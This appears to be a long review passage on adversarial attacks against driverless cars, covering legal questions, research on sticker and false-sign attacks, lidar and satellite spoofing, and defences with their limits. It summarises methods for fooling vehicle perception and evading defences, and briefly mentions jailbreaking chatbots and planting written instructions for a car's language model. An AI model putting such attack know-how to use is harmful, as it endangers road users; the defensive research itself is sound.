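Knocking down a stop sign is a crime whether or not a computer is involved. Whether altering what a machine detects counts as hacking is a less familiar question. Calo, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) examined it in *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law. They imagine an engineer at a driverless-car company who discovers how to deface stop signs so that cars speed up. The company's founder suspends his own fleet, then defaces signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

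The Act forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. It also forbids knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorisation. A prosecutor could argue that the founder used the sign to transmit information to the car. Courts have read the Act broadly when public safety was at stake. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied it to a man who jammed the radio system of a police and emergency call centre. In discussing a bank, *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) suggests the related argument that a modified image counts as transmitted code because the computer converts it into code.

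The founder's lawyers could reply that he didn't bypass any security or damage the car's detector. They could cite *United States v. Kane*, in which a court refused to apply the Act to a man who had exploited a flaw in a video poker machine by pressing its buttons in a particular order. Calo and colleagues conclude that the law is unclear. They also worry that a conviction could expose people to prosecution for similar acts, such as wearing make-up to confuse face recognition at an airport. It is also unclear whether a person who defaces a sign has attempted to attack every car that passes, including those with human drivers.

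The Supreme Court has since narrowed the Act. Its 6–3 decision in *Van Buren v. United States* in June 2021 was its first interpretation of the law, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *US Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021). The court held that people who use information they are allowed to see do not exceed their authorised access merely because their purpose is forbidden. This does little to settle the founder's case, which depends on whether a false sign transmits something that damages the car's computer. In 2022 the Justice Department told its lawyers not to prosecute good-faith security research, which should protect people who test signs to improve them. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) still describes the Act's application to attacks on AI as an open question.

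*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that talking a chatbot past its restrictions is hard to call hacking, because the user only asks questions the system will answer. A person who holds up a sign with written instructions for a car's language model could make a similar defence, although the car's owner never invited that person to give the car instructions.

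The hacking law may matter little when somebody gets hurt. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* concludes that if the altered stop sign injured bystanders, prosecutors might struggle under the Act but could probably bring another charge, such as endangerment, without much difficulty. It advises against creating a special offence for now.

The Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales reached a similar view in a joint 2022 report. In England and Wales, section 22A of the Road Traffic Act 1988 already makes it an offence to place something on or over a road, or to interfere with a vehicle or traffic equipment, when the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. This should cover removing a sign or dropping an object from a bridge. Stickers that leave a sign readable are a harder case, and a prosecutor would probably need to show that the defendant knew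 how a car would react.

The commissions recommended a more serious offence for interference that causes a driverless car to kill or seriously injure someone, but saw no need to criminalise minor acts such as splashing mud on a sign. They also wanted to close a gap that involved no deception. Under the law at the time, a group that picked up a driverless pizza-delivery vehicle and left it on top of a bus shelter would apparently have committed no offence in England and Wales.

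### What a crafted attack might offer

The sceptics' argument is weakest where it assumes that an attacker gains nothing from subtlety. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which an attack had to be undetectable, but they accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone finds it.

How much longer a stealthy attack lasts than ordinary damage depends on how quickly people report and repair the damage. The Florida witnesses suggest that this can be slow, in which case stealth helps an attacker less than it seems to. Road authorities could help settle the question by publishing how long fallen signs stay down and how long graffiti stays on signs.

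A stronger reply is that a crafted attack can be selective. A missing stop sign endangers everyone at the junction, possibly including the attacker's neighbours, while stickers that only software misreads would let human drivers stop as usual. An attacker who wants human drivers to keep stopping can't achieve that by knocking the sign over.

A deceptive pattern could single out one make of driverless car only if different makers' AI models failed on different patterns. The car camouflage that Lyu and colleagues tested suggests otherwise, since it also worked on models they had not used to design it. An attacker may not need such a pattern, because robotaxis are easy to recognise and a person with a grudge against one company can simply obstruct its cars.

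A crafted attack might also leave less evidence. A projected sign vanishes when the attacker switches off the projector, but the car's cameras may have recorded it. Whether investigators find the recording depends on how long companies keep their recordings and whether the investigators think to look for a false sign. Ordinary sabotage can be hard to prove too. At the Florida trial, the prosecution's expert said someone had pulled the sign out of the ground, while the defence's expert said something had pushed it over.

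The remaining reply is that one attack might work against many cars. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, recorded a partial dissent in the paper itself. For security, he argued, the sheer number of possible errors usually matters less than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. If one pattern worked at many junctions, an expert could design it once and give it to people with no expertise. The effort per attack would then be

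$$c = \frac{D}{n} + v$$

where $D$ is the effort of designing the pattern, $n$ is the number of times people use it, and $v$ is the effort of putting it in place each time. With enough uses, $D/n$ becomes negligible and the crafted attack is no longer much harder than ordinary sabotage. It isn't easier either, because someone still has to visit each sign.

This reply therefore depends on whether the same pattern works in different places and weather, and against complete cars as well as isolated models. It also depends on how fast makers respond. Once a maker has identified a pattern, a software update may protect its whole fleet, whereas a road crew has to put each fallen sign back up.

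## Whether laboratory attacks defeat a complete vehicle

The three views differ first on whether an attack that fools a model in the laboratory also defeats a complete car. If such attacks usually fail against complete cars, the sceptics have a stronger case for worrying more about ordinary sabotage.

### Tests on four commercial cars

Until recently, researchers had tried these sign attacks on at most one commercial car model at a time. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent models from popular brands in their paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. Each car reads signs with a camera and shows them on the dashboard. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph speed limit signs (one did both), which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

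The researchers reproduced three earlier hiding attacks that use printed stickers. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the researchers had to use transfer attacks, designing each one on two public models. This gave them six patterns for each function and 30 combinations in all. For each combination, they drove past the altered sign three times at 5 miles an hour, on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when a driver would need it.

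In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two involved the same car, and in both the attack hid the stop sign on all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent on models that were not used to design the attacks.

Those earlier figures also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The attack with the best reported transfer rate, 89.8 per cent, failed against every car. One of the two successful patterns came from an attack with a reported rate of only 18.9 per cent. The car that missed the stop sign still read the speed limit sign on every run. An attacker who can't test a pattern on the target car could not reliably predict whether it would work. But the risk to owners of the vulnerable model is higher than the low average suggests, because that model missed the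 stop sign every time with two of the six patterns.

Three failed runs are weak evidence about any single combination, because an attack that worked 63 per cent of the time would still fail three times in a row about 5 per cent of the time. The 84 failed runs together are much stronger evidence that these patterns seldom transfer to commercial cars.

Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the estimate counts every car sold by five brands, while the researchers tested one model from each of four brands.

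### A car that remembers signs

The researchers' leading explanation for the failures is that most of these cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign, waited for up to a minute, and then drove past where it had been. Three of the four cars still responded to the missing sign. Ordinary tracking software drops an object within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign until they had passed its position.

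To defeat such a car, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car might otherwise detect the sign. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are $n$ such moments, and that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. If $h$ is the chance of hiding a real sign at each moment and $a$ is the chance of making a false one appear, then

$$P(\text{hidden throughout}) = h^n, \qquad P(\text{false sign appears}) = 1-(1-a)^n$$

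Over 20 moments, an attack that hides the sign 90 per cent of the time at each moment has a $0.9^{20}$, or about 12 per cent, chance of hiding it throughout. An attack that makes a false sign appear only 10 per cent of the time at each moment has a $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88 per cent, chance of making it appear at least once.

| Moments at which the car could detect a sign | Hiding attack, 90% at each moment | Appearing attack, 10% at each moment |
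|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

The moments are probably not fully independent, because two camera frames taken a fraction of a second apart look almost the same, and a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the attack either worked at every moment or failed at every moment, the chances would stay at 90 and 10 per cent however many moments there were. The true values probably lie between these and the ones calculated by assuming independence.

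The number of moments is also uncertain. Wang, Xie and colleagues use two to five in their example, because the cars could memorise a sign within a second and a sign is usually in view for at least two to five seconds. A car travelling at 25 miles an hour covers the last 30 metres in 2.7 seconds. To fit 20 separate moments into that time, the car would have to memorise a sign in less than a seventh of a second. It may be able to, since the experiment showed only that one second was enough.

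Researchers had usually reported an attack's average success rate over the whole approach, which can be very misleading for a car with this kind of memory. An attack that always works on the far half of the approach and never on the near half averages 50 per cent, but a hiding attack with that pattern would always fail and an appearing attack would always succeed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore recalculated the success rates of the earlier hiding attacks, using printed signs outdoors and multiplying the rates along the approach. Even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model, success rates fell from 57, 87 and 48 per cent to 7, 45 and 5 per cent respectively. On models not used to design the patterns, the average fell from 39 to 13 per cent. Success rates for appearing attacks rose. One earlier paper had proposed both kinds of attack, and by the usual average its hiding attack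 was about three times as successful as its appearing attack. Once the researchers accounted for the system's memory, the appearing attack succeeded 88 per cent of the time and the hiding attack 45 per cent.

Memory can't fully explain the results on the four cars, because the car without it resisted every attack and the car that missed the stop sign has it. The low test speed may also have helped the cars. At 5 miles an hour a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with four or five seconds at 25 miles an hour, so it had far more chances to detect the sign. The same attacks might succeed more often at normal speeds.

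The researchers tested the four cars only with attacks meant to stop them detecting a real sign, so the 6.67 per cent figure does not show how the cars would respond to a false one. Judging by the arithmetic, false signs are probably the greater weakness, and a Tesla did stop for one that Nassi and colleagues hid in a hamburger commercial. The researchers also did not test stickers that make a stop sign look like a speed limit sign. The effect of such stickers would depend on whether a car lets a later reading replace the one in its memory.

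### Between a missed sign and a missed stop

An error on a dashboard display does not necessarily lead to a crash. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied how detection errors affect a car's driving. They printed full-size stop signs with patterns from three earlier attacks designed to hide signs from detection models, filmed them at distances from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often four models detected each sign at each distance. They then reproduced those detection rates in a simulator, where a car with tracking, planning and control software approached the sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles an hour.

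The most successful attack made the model it targeted miss the sign in 71 per cent of frames. But the simulated car never passed the stop line under any attack, in ten runs at each speed.

The pattern accounted for very little of the 71 per cent. The model was old and couldn't detect even an unaltered stop sign from more than 20 metres away. Averaged over the same distances, it missed the ordinary sign about 66 per cent of the time.

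The other attacks mostly worked at the wrong distances. A car travelling at speed $v$ and braking at a rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 30 miles an hour, with hard braking of 6 metres per second squared, that is about 15 metres. One pattern hid the sign well from far away, but the model still found it in 90 per cent of frames between 15 and 20 metres, which was early enough to stop.

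Tracking makes the attack harder still. With the settings in Baidu's Apollo software, the car starts tracking an object after detecting it in four consecutive frames and stops only after missing it in six consecutive frames. If a pattern hides the sign in 60 per cent of frames, and each frame is independent, the chance of missing it in any particular six frames is $0.6^6$, or about 5 per cent. The simulator also treated frames as independent, dropping detections at random. Real misses probably come in clusters, which would make a run of six more likely, so the simulation may have understated the attack's chance of success.

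The original sign attacks failed against the whole system largely because nobody had designed them for a moving car. Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the patterns to work best at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop. For one model, the share of frames in which the pattern hid the sign rose from 41 to 62 per cent. Across the models and speeds they compared, the share of runs in which the car ran the stop sign rose from zero to about 70 per cent. The dirt-like road patch and the altered traffic cone described earlier were also designed with more of the driving system in mind, and both caused crashes in simulation.

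How hard the car brakes also matters. In further simulations at 35 miles an hour, one of the original attacks never worked when the car could brake hard, but it made the car run the sign in up to half the trials when the car braked more gently, at 3.4 metres per second squared.

The good result for stop signs does not extend to people. Wang, Luo and colleagues tested a T-shirt pattern that an earlier team had designed to hide the wearer from cameras. Averaged over three detection models, the original pattern led to a collision in 7 per cent of simulated runs at 25 miles an hour and 80 per cent at 35. Braking distance roughly doubles between those speeds, so the car has to detect the person from much further away. Across all speeds, the original pattern caused collisions in about 47 per cent of runs and a redesigned one in about 82 per cent. The simulated cars detected people by camera alone,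 but lidar would give a driverless taxi another way to detect the wearer.

### Closed-loop tests of newer driving models

Newer research systems often use end-to-end models, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. Having fewer separate stages in which to catch an error could let attacks carry through more easily, but closed-loop tests suggest that this depends on what the attacker wants the car to do.

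In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), Wong, Li and colleagues placed patterns along routes in the CARLA driving simulator to test three complete driving programs. They knew the details of each program's vision model but left the software around it unchanged. Patterns designed to stop the car worked against all three programs.

Patterns designed to steer the car off course failed to do so. In TCP and NEAT, the two programs whose results the researchers describe in detail, the pattern caused the vision model to choose the wrong direction, but the car stayed on its route. Both programs compare the model's chosen direction with the next GPS point on the route, and follow the GPS point if the two differ too much. In TCP, the pattern pushed the car out of its lane only when the researchers switched off this rule. NEAT stayed on course even without the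 rule, probably because of the controller that turns its planned path into steering.

These simple rules gave much of the protection one would hope for from a better vision model. They don't help against a false stop, because a stationary car doesn't deviate from its route. They also rely on the satellite position, which an attacker might falsify separately.

The attacker had some advantages in this test. The researchers turned off the simulator's lighting on their patterns, because sunlight would otherwise have washed out the colours. None of the three programs used lidar. But the attacker could not change or move the pattern once it was up.

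Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, gave the attacker more control. In their simulations, a vehicle ahead of the target showed it images and changed them according to how the target responded. The aim was to lead the target to a different destination without a crash. The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 routes against each of two driving models. It succeeded less often on longer routes; across both models, 25 of 26 attempts succeeded on routes with one junction and 20 of 26 on routes with three.

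One of those models was a version of TCP, which had resisted Wong and colleagues' steering patterns. The two teams may not have tested the same overriding rules, so their results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest that being able to react helps an attacker considerably, just as being able to correct its course helps the car. The attack became less effective in heavy rain or when low sun reflected off the vehicle ahead. Both driving models relied mainly on a front camera. The team also tried the attack on a small model car indoors, but this is a much weaker test than one on a full-size vehicle in traffic.

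### What a driving score leaves out

Both programs that Sahu and colleagues tested in 2026 use lidar as well as cameras, but the researchers disturbed only the camera images. They scored each drive by multiplying the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for each offence, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle. A car that finished the route but hit two vehicles would score $100 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 36$. The table gives the scores when the images were blurred, as they might be if sound waves disturbed the camera's stabiliser.

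| Camera frames blurred | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74 |
| One in 11 | 36 | 70 |
| One in four | 18 | 26 |
| All | 0.1 | 1.5 |

So working lidar did not make up for complete camera failure in either program. Interfuser coped better with occasional blurring, which the researchers credit to its separate safety controller. The controller's caution also made Interfuser so slow that it ran out of time on the undisturbed drive, which is why it scored only 74 there.

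The results for two other attacks were much less regular. Interfuser scored 100 in several runs with simulated electromagnetic interference, higher than its score without any. Under the strongest interference, Transfuser scored almost zero when the attack affected every frame but 100 when it affected one frame in four. All the tests used a single route of 1,130 metres, and chance events in traffic could easily explain such differences. The large effect of continuous blurring looks real, but the smaller differences are too noisy to rank the attacks.

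Different failures can also produce similar overall scores. Transfuser scored near zero in the run with the strongest continuous interference because it got stuck, completing less than 1 per cent of the route with no recorded offences. It also scored near zero under blurring, but because of many collisions and other offences. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by recording separately how often an attacked car stalls, leaves the road, strays from its route or hits something.

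A driving model can also score poorly without being deceived. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) describes closed-loop tests in which end-to-end models' scores fell sharply when nearby cars drove in a deliberately hostile way. This gives the sceptics some support, since anyone with an ordinary car could cause the same kind of trouble.

Two other studies from 2026 report large errors, but in neither did the errors change how a car moved. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners that choose from a fixed list of possible paths, up to 16,384 in one case. Each planner scores the paths and takes the highest-scoring one, so a small change to the camera image can switch its choice from a safe path to an unsafe one. The researchers had full knowledge of the planners and direct access to the front camera's image, and they produced collision rates of 26 to 51 per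 cent, measured against recorded driving. None of the four planners checks the chosen path before using it. The results support having a separate check, which Waymo says its cars have.

In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran their models on an Audi Q8 as it drove. The attack moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres, but the predictions never controlled the car. The researchers altered the list of objects and measurements inside the software rather than anything the sensors detected, so an attacker would have to break into the car to do the same.

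### Driver assistance and driverless fleets

The four commercial cars had driver assistance, and the simulators ran research driving programs. Wong and colleagues knew of no deployed vehicle that used the programs they attacked. There appears to be no published test of a crafted perception attack on a car from an operating driverless fleet, though one may have attracted little notice, and companies may have run such tests privately. The public evidence about robotaxis is indirect.

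It is hard to say whether a driverless taxi would be easier or harder to fool than the cars surveyed. The signs on the car park roof were on no map, and Wang, Xie and colleagues found no evidence that 12 of the 13 sign-reading brands they surveyed used anything but a camera to read signs. A driverless taxi's map should make it harder to fool with a hidden sign than any of those cars. The map would help against a false sign only if the software gave it priority over the camera, and a car that always did so would ignore a real temporary sign at roadworks.

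Simplified test systems can mislead in other ways. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* points out that full driving systems such as Apollo and Autoware switch between several algorithms depending on the situation, while researchers often combine just one detector, one tracker and one predictor. An attack that works on the simpler system might fail when a real car switches algorithms, or might work only in situations the researchers never tried.

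## Whether defences can close the openings

Few of the systems researchers have attacked had a defence designed to stop a deliberate attacker. The features that protected them best, such as a car's memory of road signs, were usually there for other reasons. Engineers have also developed defences specifically against attacks on the sensors, the trained models and the software around the models.

### Lidar pulses that are hard to imitate

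A lidar that can recognise its own pulses can reject false echoes. Some commercial lidars do this by fingerprinting, which relies on the gap between two pulses. An attacker who floods the sensor with pulses can still get some false echoes accepted, because some pairs will have the right gap by chance.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a lidar chip that should make such accidents rarer. For every shot $k$, the lidar picks a random gap $\Delta t_k$ between two pulses and a random ratio $r_k$ between their strengths. It accepts a pair of echoes with gap $\Delta\hat t$ and ratio $\hat r$ only if

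$$|\Delta\hat t - \Delta t_k| \le \tau \quad\text{and}\quad |\hat r - r_k| \le \epsilon$$

where $\tau$ and $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. An echo's strength depends on the distance and the surface, but both pulses hit the same surface almost at once, so the ratio between them hardly changes.

To see why the second condition helps, suppose a random pair of pulses has a one in ten chance of matching the gap and a one in ten chance of matching the ratio. With 20 pairs, an attacker has an 88 per cent chance of getting at least one past a check on the gap alone, but an 18 per cent chance of getting at least one past both checks.

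The researchers attacked a prototype while it measured the distance to a pedestrian 40 metres away. Every measurement failed without the fingerprint, and 73 per cent succeeded with it. But the test was limited to one attack and took place indoors. The researchers also scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards, instead of having the chip check the pulses itself. An attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses back to it would also copy the fingerprint, so the researchers say this attack needs a different defence.

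Sato, Suzuki and colleagues point out that doubling the number of pulses in a lidar's fingerprint doubles the laser power, which may harm people's eyes, and that using power for authentication shortens the lidar's range. Varying the strength of two pulses makes the fingerprint more elaborate without adding pulses, though the weaker pulse presumably limits the range.

### Authenticated satellite signals

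Europe's Galileo satellites have let civilian users check their signals since 24 July 2025. A satellite broadcasts its navigation data, including its orbit and the time, followed by a short code that the system computes from the data with a secret key. The receiver stores the data and the code until the system reveals the key, then checks that all three agree. Anyone can use the key once it is public, but by then it is too late to forge a message that should have arrived earlier.

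The receiver also has to know that the key is genuine. The operator makes the keys in a chain,

$$K_i = \text{Hash}(K_{i+1})$$

and reveals them in reverse order, starting with $K_1$. A hash function is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. A receiver can therefore confirm that each new key leads back to the earlier ones, while an attacker can't work out the next key from those already public.

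This protection depends on the receiver's clock. In *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned a receiver's clock back so that old keys seemed current, then sent it forged signals with valid codes. Without breaking the cryptography, they made two commercial receivers and two software ones report positions the researchers chose. A car whose clock outsiders can't change should reject these signals, so the remedy is to protect the receiver's time source.

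Even with a correct clock, the code authenticates only the content of the message. A receiver works out its distance from a satellite by timing the signal's arrival, so an attacker who delays a genuine signal can still shift the computed position. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) states that the service does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming, but helps receivers identify unauthenticated data. A second service will authenticate the timing signal too, and the Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* describes it as close to ready. A comparable method for GPS, CHIMERA, is still experimental, and the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Navigation Technology Satellite* page lists it among the tests for a single research satellite.

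### Training on attacked inputs

The most direct way to protect a model is to include attacked images in its training. Where an attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that makes the model most wrong, the engineer adjusts the model's internal numbers $\theta$ to make even that worst case as harmless as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta}\, L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

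Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training images. The method does not slow the model down on the road. However, the model learns to resist the attacks used in training, and real attackers may use different ones.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, measured how far the protection extends. They trained one detector on stop signs with hostile patches, then tested it on patches attached to other things. They compared it with their own defence, also called AdROD, which uses random numbers to create ten slightly different detectors for every frame and combines their results. A patch designed for one fixed detector should work less well on detectors that did not exist when the attacker designed it. The table gives the share of images with digitally added patches in which the attack succeeded.

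| Attacked object | No defence | Trained on attacked stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 73% | 19% | 20% |
| Person, rectangular patch | 69% | 68% | 17% |
| Car, patch in a fixed position | 91% | 61% | 25% |
| Car, patch in varying positions | 87% | 50% | 29% |

Training on stop signs worked well for stop signs, helped somewhat with cars and did almost nothing for people. It also slightly lowered the detector's accuracy on ordinary images, from 0.562 to 0.539 on a scale from 0 to 1. AdROD lowered accuracy about as much, to 0.541, and protected a wider range of objects, but it needed 13 times as much computing. On a small onboard computer, that cut the detector's speed from 67 frames a second to about five, so a car going 30 miles an hour would travel 2.5 metres between frames.

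### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a mathematical proof that no attack of a stated kind can change a model's answer on a particular picture. Unlike the previous two methods, it therefore covers attacks of that kind that nobody has tried. For patches, as *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) explains, this means the model will still give the correct label however the attacker changes the pixels in one region of limited size.

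For its proof, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes many copies of a picture and blanks out a different square in each. It spaces the squares so that, wherever an attacker's patch lies, exactly six copies hide it completely, and the attacker has no influence over those six. If the classifier mislabels all the other copies, the correct label is the one that appears exactly six times.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs of everyday things, the method labelled 84.5 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 84.8 per cent for the same model without a defence. For a patch covering 2 per cent of the picture, 75.5 per cent of the pictures had a certificate, which left about a quarter with no guarantee.

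The cost is the number of copies. The pictures were 224 pixels wide, the blank squares 48 and the patch 32. By the paper's formula, hiding every possible patch once takes

$$\left(\frac{224}{48-32}\right)^2 = 14^2 = 196$$

copies, and hiding it six times takes 1,176. At 10 frames a second, the car would have to run the model nearly 12,000 times a second.

If a stop sign 75 centimetres wide fills the picture, a square patch covering 2 per cent of the picture is about 11 centimetres across. The certificate covers one such patch, with any design and in any position. It does not cover the separate stickers that Eykholt and colleagues put on their sign, or the camouflage that Lyu, Zhou and colleagues stuck over a whole Audi. Raising the size limit doesn't solve the problem, because the guarantees weaken as patches get larger. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which certifies models that label several things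 in one picture, reports fairly strong guarantees for patches of up to 2 per cent of the picture, but almost none at 32 per cent.

Researchers also calculate these figures on test pictures whose correct labels they know. A car on the road doesn't have the correct label, so it can't determine whether the sign ahead is among the three-quarters with a guarantee. A weaker kind of certificate guarantees only that the model will raise a warning if a patch has changed its answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes tests of this weaker certificate on German traffic signs, again with a 2 per cent patch.

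Finding an object in a whole street scene is harder still. *ObjectSeeker* (2022) describes a certified detector that blanks out everything on one side of a line, repeats this for many lines, and collects the objects it finds in the parts still visible. In tests by Wu and colleagues, the detector took 97 times as long as an ordinary one. It reduced the success of their stop-sign attack only from 73 to 65 per cent, because the patch was on the sign and blanking out the patch also removed much of the sign.

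### Checking whether the scene makes sense

Another approach is to check the model's output without changing the model. Real objects don't vanish from one frame to the next, so a sign that suddenly disappears is suspicious. Wu and colleagues used this idea in a second version of AdROD that needs less computing. A tracker monitors the ordinary detector and switches on the changing detectors only when a tracked object has been missing for three frames in a row. The rest of the time, the defence adds only about 3 per cent to the computing.

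An outdoor test of the defence used a printed patch on a real stop sign. Between 8 and 4 metres away, the undefended detector missed the sign in every frame. With the defence, it missed the sign in an average of 6 per cent of frames over the whole approach. Reacting after a single missing frame lowered this to 3 per cent, but then almost every ordinary flicker in detection triggered the defence. Waiting for five frames raised it to 8 per cent. The defence did less well in a separate trial, which used images that a third party recorded from a vehicle at 20 kilometres an hour. There it reduced the attack's success rate from 76 to 35 per cent. The defence also can't help if the detector never finds the sign, because it only reacts when a detected sign disappears.

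Lidar data can also be checked for physical consistency. A real car blocks the laser and leaves an empty shadow in the points behind it, but a false car may not. Nonaka and colleagues list several defences that look for shadows, for objects visible through other objects, or for sudden changes over time. They point out that these checks come too late to restore an echo that an attacker has replaced. The car may therefore detect that something is wrong but still be unable to locate the pedestrian.

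Checks on the car's position can be hard to tune. Nagata and colleagues compared lidar with the motion sensors, but had trouble choosing the right sensitivity for this check on an unfamiliar route. As mentioned, a car that checks signs against a map may reject a real temporary sign.

Checks like these are better at catching false signals than at catching altered objects. A stop sign with a sticker on it can pass them because it is a real object that stays still, is at the right distance, and is where the map shows it.

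### A detector for attacks

A separate model can examine the camera images for signs of tampering, rather than checking individual objects. Sahu and colleagues built one called AD², which compares images from three cameras with overlapping views, both with each other and with the previous set. It labels the latest images as normal or as showing one of three attacks: blurring by sound waves, electromagnetic interference, or small digital changes that create false objects.

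In a test on 4,450 samples from the CARLA driving simulator, 1,780 of them normal, AD² detected every attack, identified each type correctly and raised no false alarms. Each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, which is negligible next to the 50 milliseconds between frames.

A perfect score on this test is less reassuring than it sounds. The test attacks were the same three types that the researchers had used in training, and all the test images came from one simulated route. The number of normal samples also limits what the test can show about false alarms. By the rule used earlier for fatal crashes, no errors in 1,780 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to

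$$\frac{3}{1780} \approx 0.17\%$$

or one in about 590. At 20 frames a second, that would be a false alarm every 30 seconds. An older detector in the same comparison, CyberDet, got 98 per cent of the samples right, but it misjudged 2.5 per cent of the normal ones. That would mean a false alarm every two seconds.

### The cost of a false alarm

Even a far better detector would cause trouble if each alarm made the car brake hard. Suppose it errs once in 10,000 normal frames and the camera takes 10 frames a second. The average time between false alarms is

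$$\frac{10{,}000}{10} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds}$$

or about 17 minutes. A taxi that drove for ten hours a day would brake hard for no reason 36 times, and a fleet of 3,000 would do so 108,000 times.

At 30 miles an hour, a car braking hard stops in about 15 metres. A driver behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 20 metres before braking, and then needs the same 15 metres to stop. Anyone following less than 20 metres behind would hit the taxi.

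Nearly all of the alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. If one frame in a million is under attack and the detector catches every one, the chance that a given alarm is real is

$$\frac{0.000001}{0.000001 + 0.0001} \approx 1\%$$

Waiting for three alarms in a row would remove many of the false ones, but the car would travel about 4 metres at this speed during the wait. It would remove fewer false alarms than if errors in consecutive frames were independent.

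The better answer is to choose a response that causes little disruption. Wu and colleagues let an alarm trigger extra computing, which no passenger would notice. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues suggest slowing down, as people do when they can't see well, though they regard the right response as an open problem. Sahu and colleagues propose switching to a backup controller that could park the car. If an alarm makes the car stop, someone who only wants to block a street can do it by setting off the alarm, without having to deceive the car's perception.

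### Attackers who know the defence

A defence that works against existing attacks may fail against one designed to defeat it. In the 2023 study of nine lidars, lidar fingerprinting looked like the best protection against hiding attacks, but the attack tested was not designed to get round it. Two years later, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues designed one that was, using a much denser flood of laser pulses. It removed more than 96 per cent of the points in the target area on all three commercial lidars they tried.

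Several of the same researchers then helped to design the chip that varies both gap and strength. They have tested it against the older flooding attack but not yet against the one that defeated fingerprinting, so the chip's 73 per cent is best read as an upper estimate.

Camera defences have failed in the same way. One program in the comparison by Wu and colleagues smooths out areas of sharp contrast, which are common in hostile patches. It reduced the success rate of an ordinary patch from 73 to 52 per cent, but a patch with a smooth texture succeeded 41 per cent of the time with the defence and 38 per cent without it. However, the smooth patch was only about half as effective as the ordinary one on an undefended detector. Another program removes suspicious patches from the image. It cut the success rate of a square patch on a person from 59 to 12 per cent, but that of a rectangular one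 only from 69 to 64, so an attacker could avoid most of its effect by changing the patch's shape.

For this reason, security researchers usually assume that an attacker knows how a system works and lacks only its secret keys or random numbers. Wu and colleagues made this assumption for their strongest attacker. Sahu and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker knew nothing about AD². They argue that evading it would take very precise sound or radio signals, which background noise would disturb. This is plausible for those two attacks, but nobody has tested it.

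Good performance in normal driving does not show how well a system will withstand an attack. Mohan and colleagues ran three path-predicting models on an Audi. The models were almost equally accurate before the researchers attacked them, but their errors under attack differed by metres.

### What operators disclose

Waymo has published the number and types of its sensors and an outline of its software, and has said that its cars run a separate check on each planned path. These features serve ordinary safety and probably help against some attacks too. No operator of driverless cars appears to have published how often its cars resist deliberate deception, how it tests them against informed attackers, or how often its defences raise false alarms.

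Lidar makers also do not release the details of their fingerprinting, according to Sato, Suzuki and colleagues. The researchers inferred that the pattern lies in the gap between two pulses, and that was enough for them to defeat the fingerprinting. Their paper does not report what any company changed after they warned of the attack.

Operators have a fair reason to keep some details secret, because a full description of a defence would help attackers get round it. But Galileo publishes its whole authentication method and keeps only the unreleased keys secret, and this openness let outsiders find the weakness in receivers' clocks. A robotaxi company could keep its designs private and still publish how often its defences fail or raise false alarms when tested by informed attackers.

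## What hostile people have done to driverless cars

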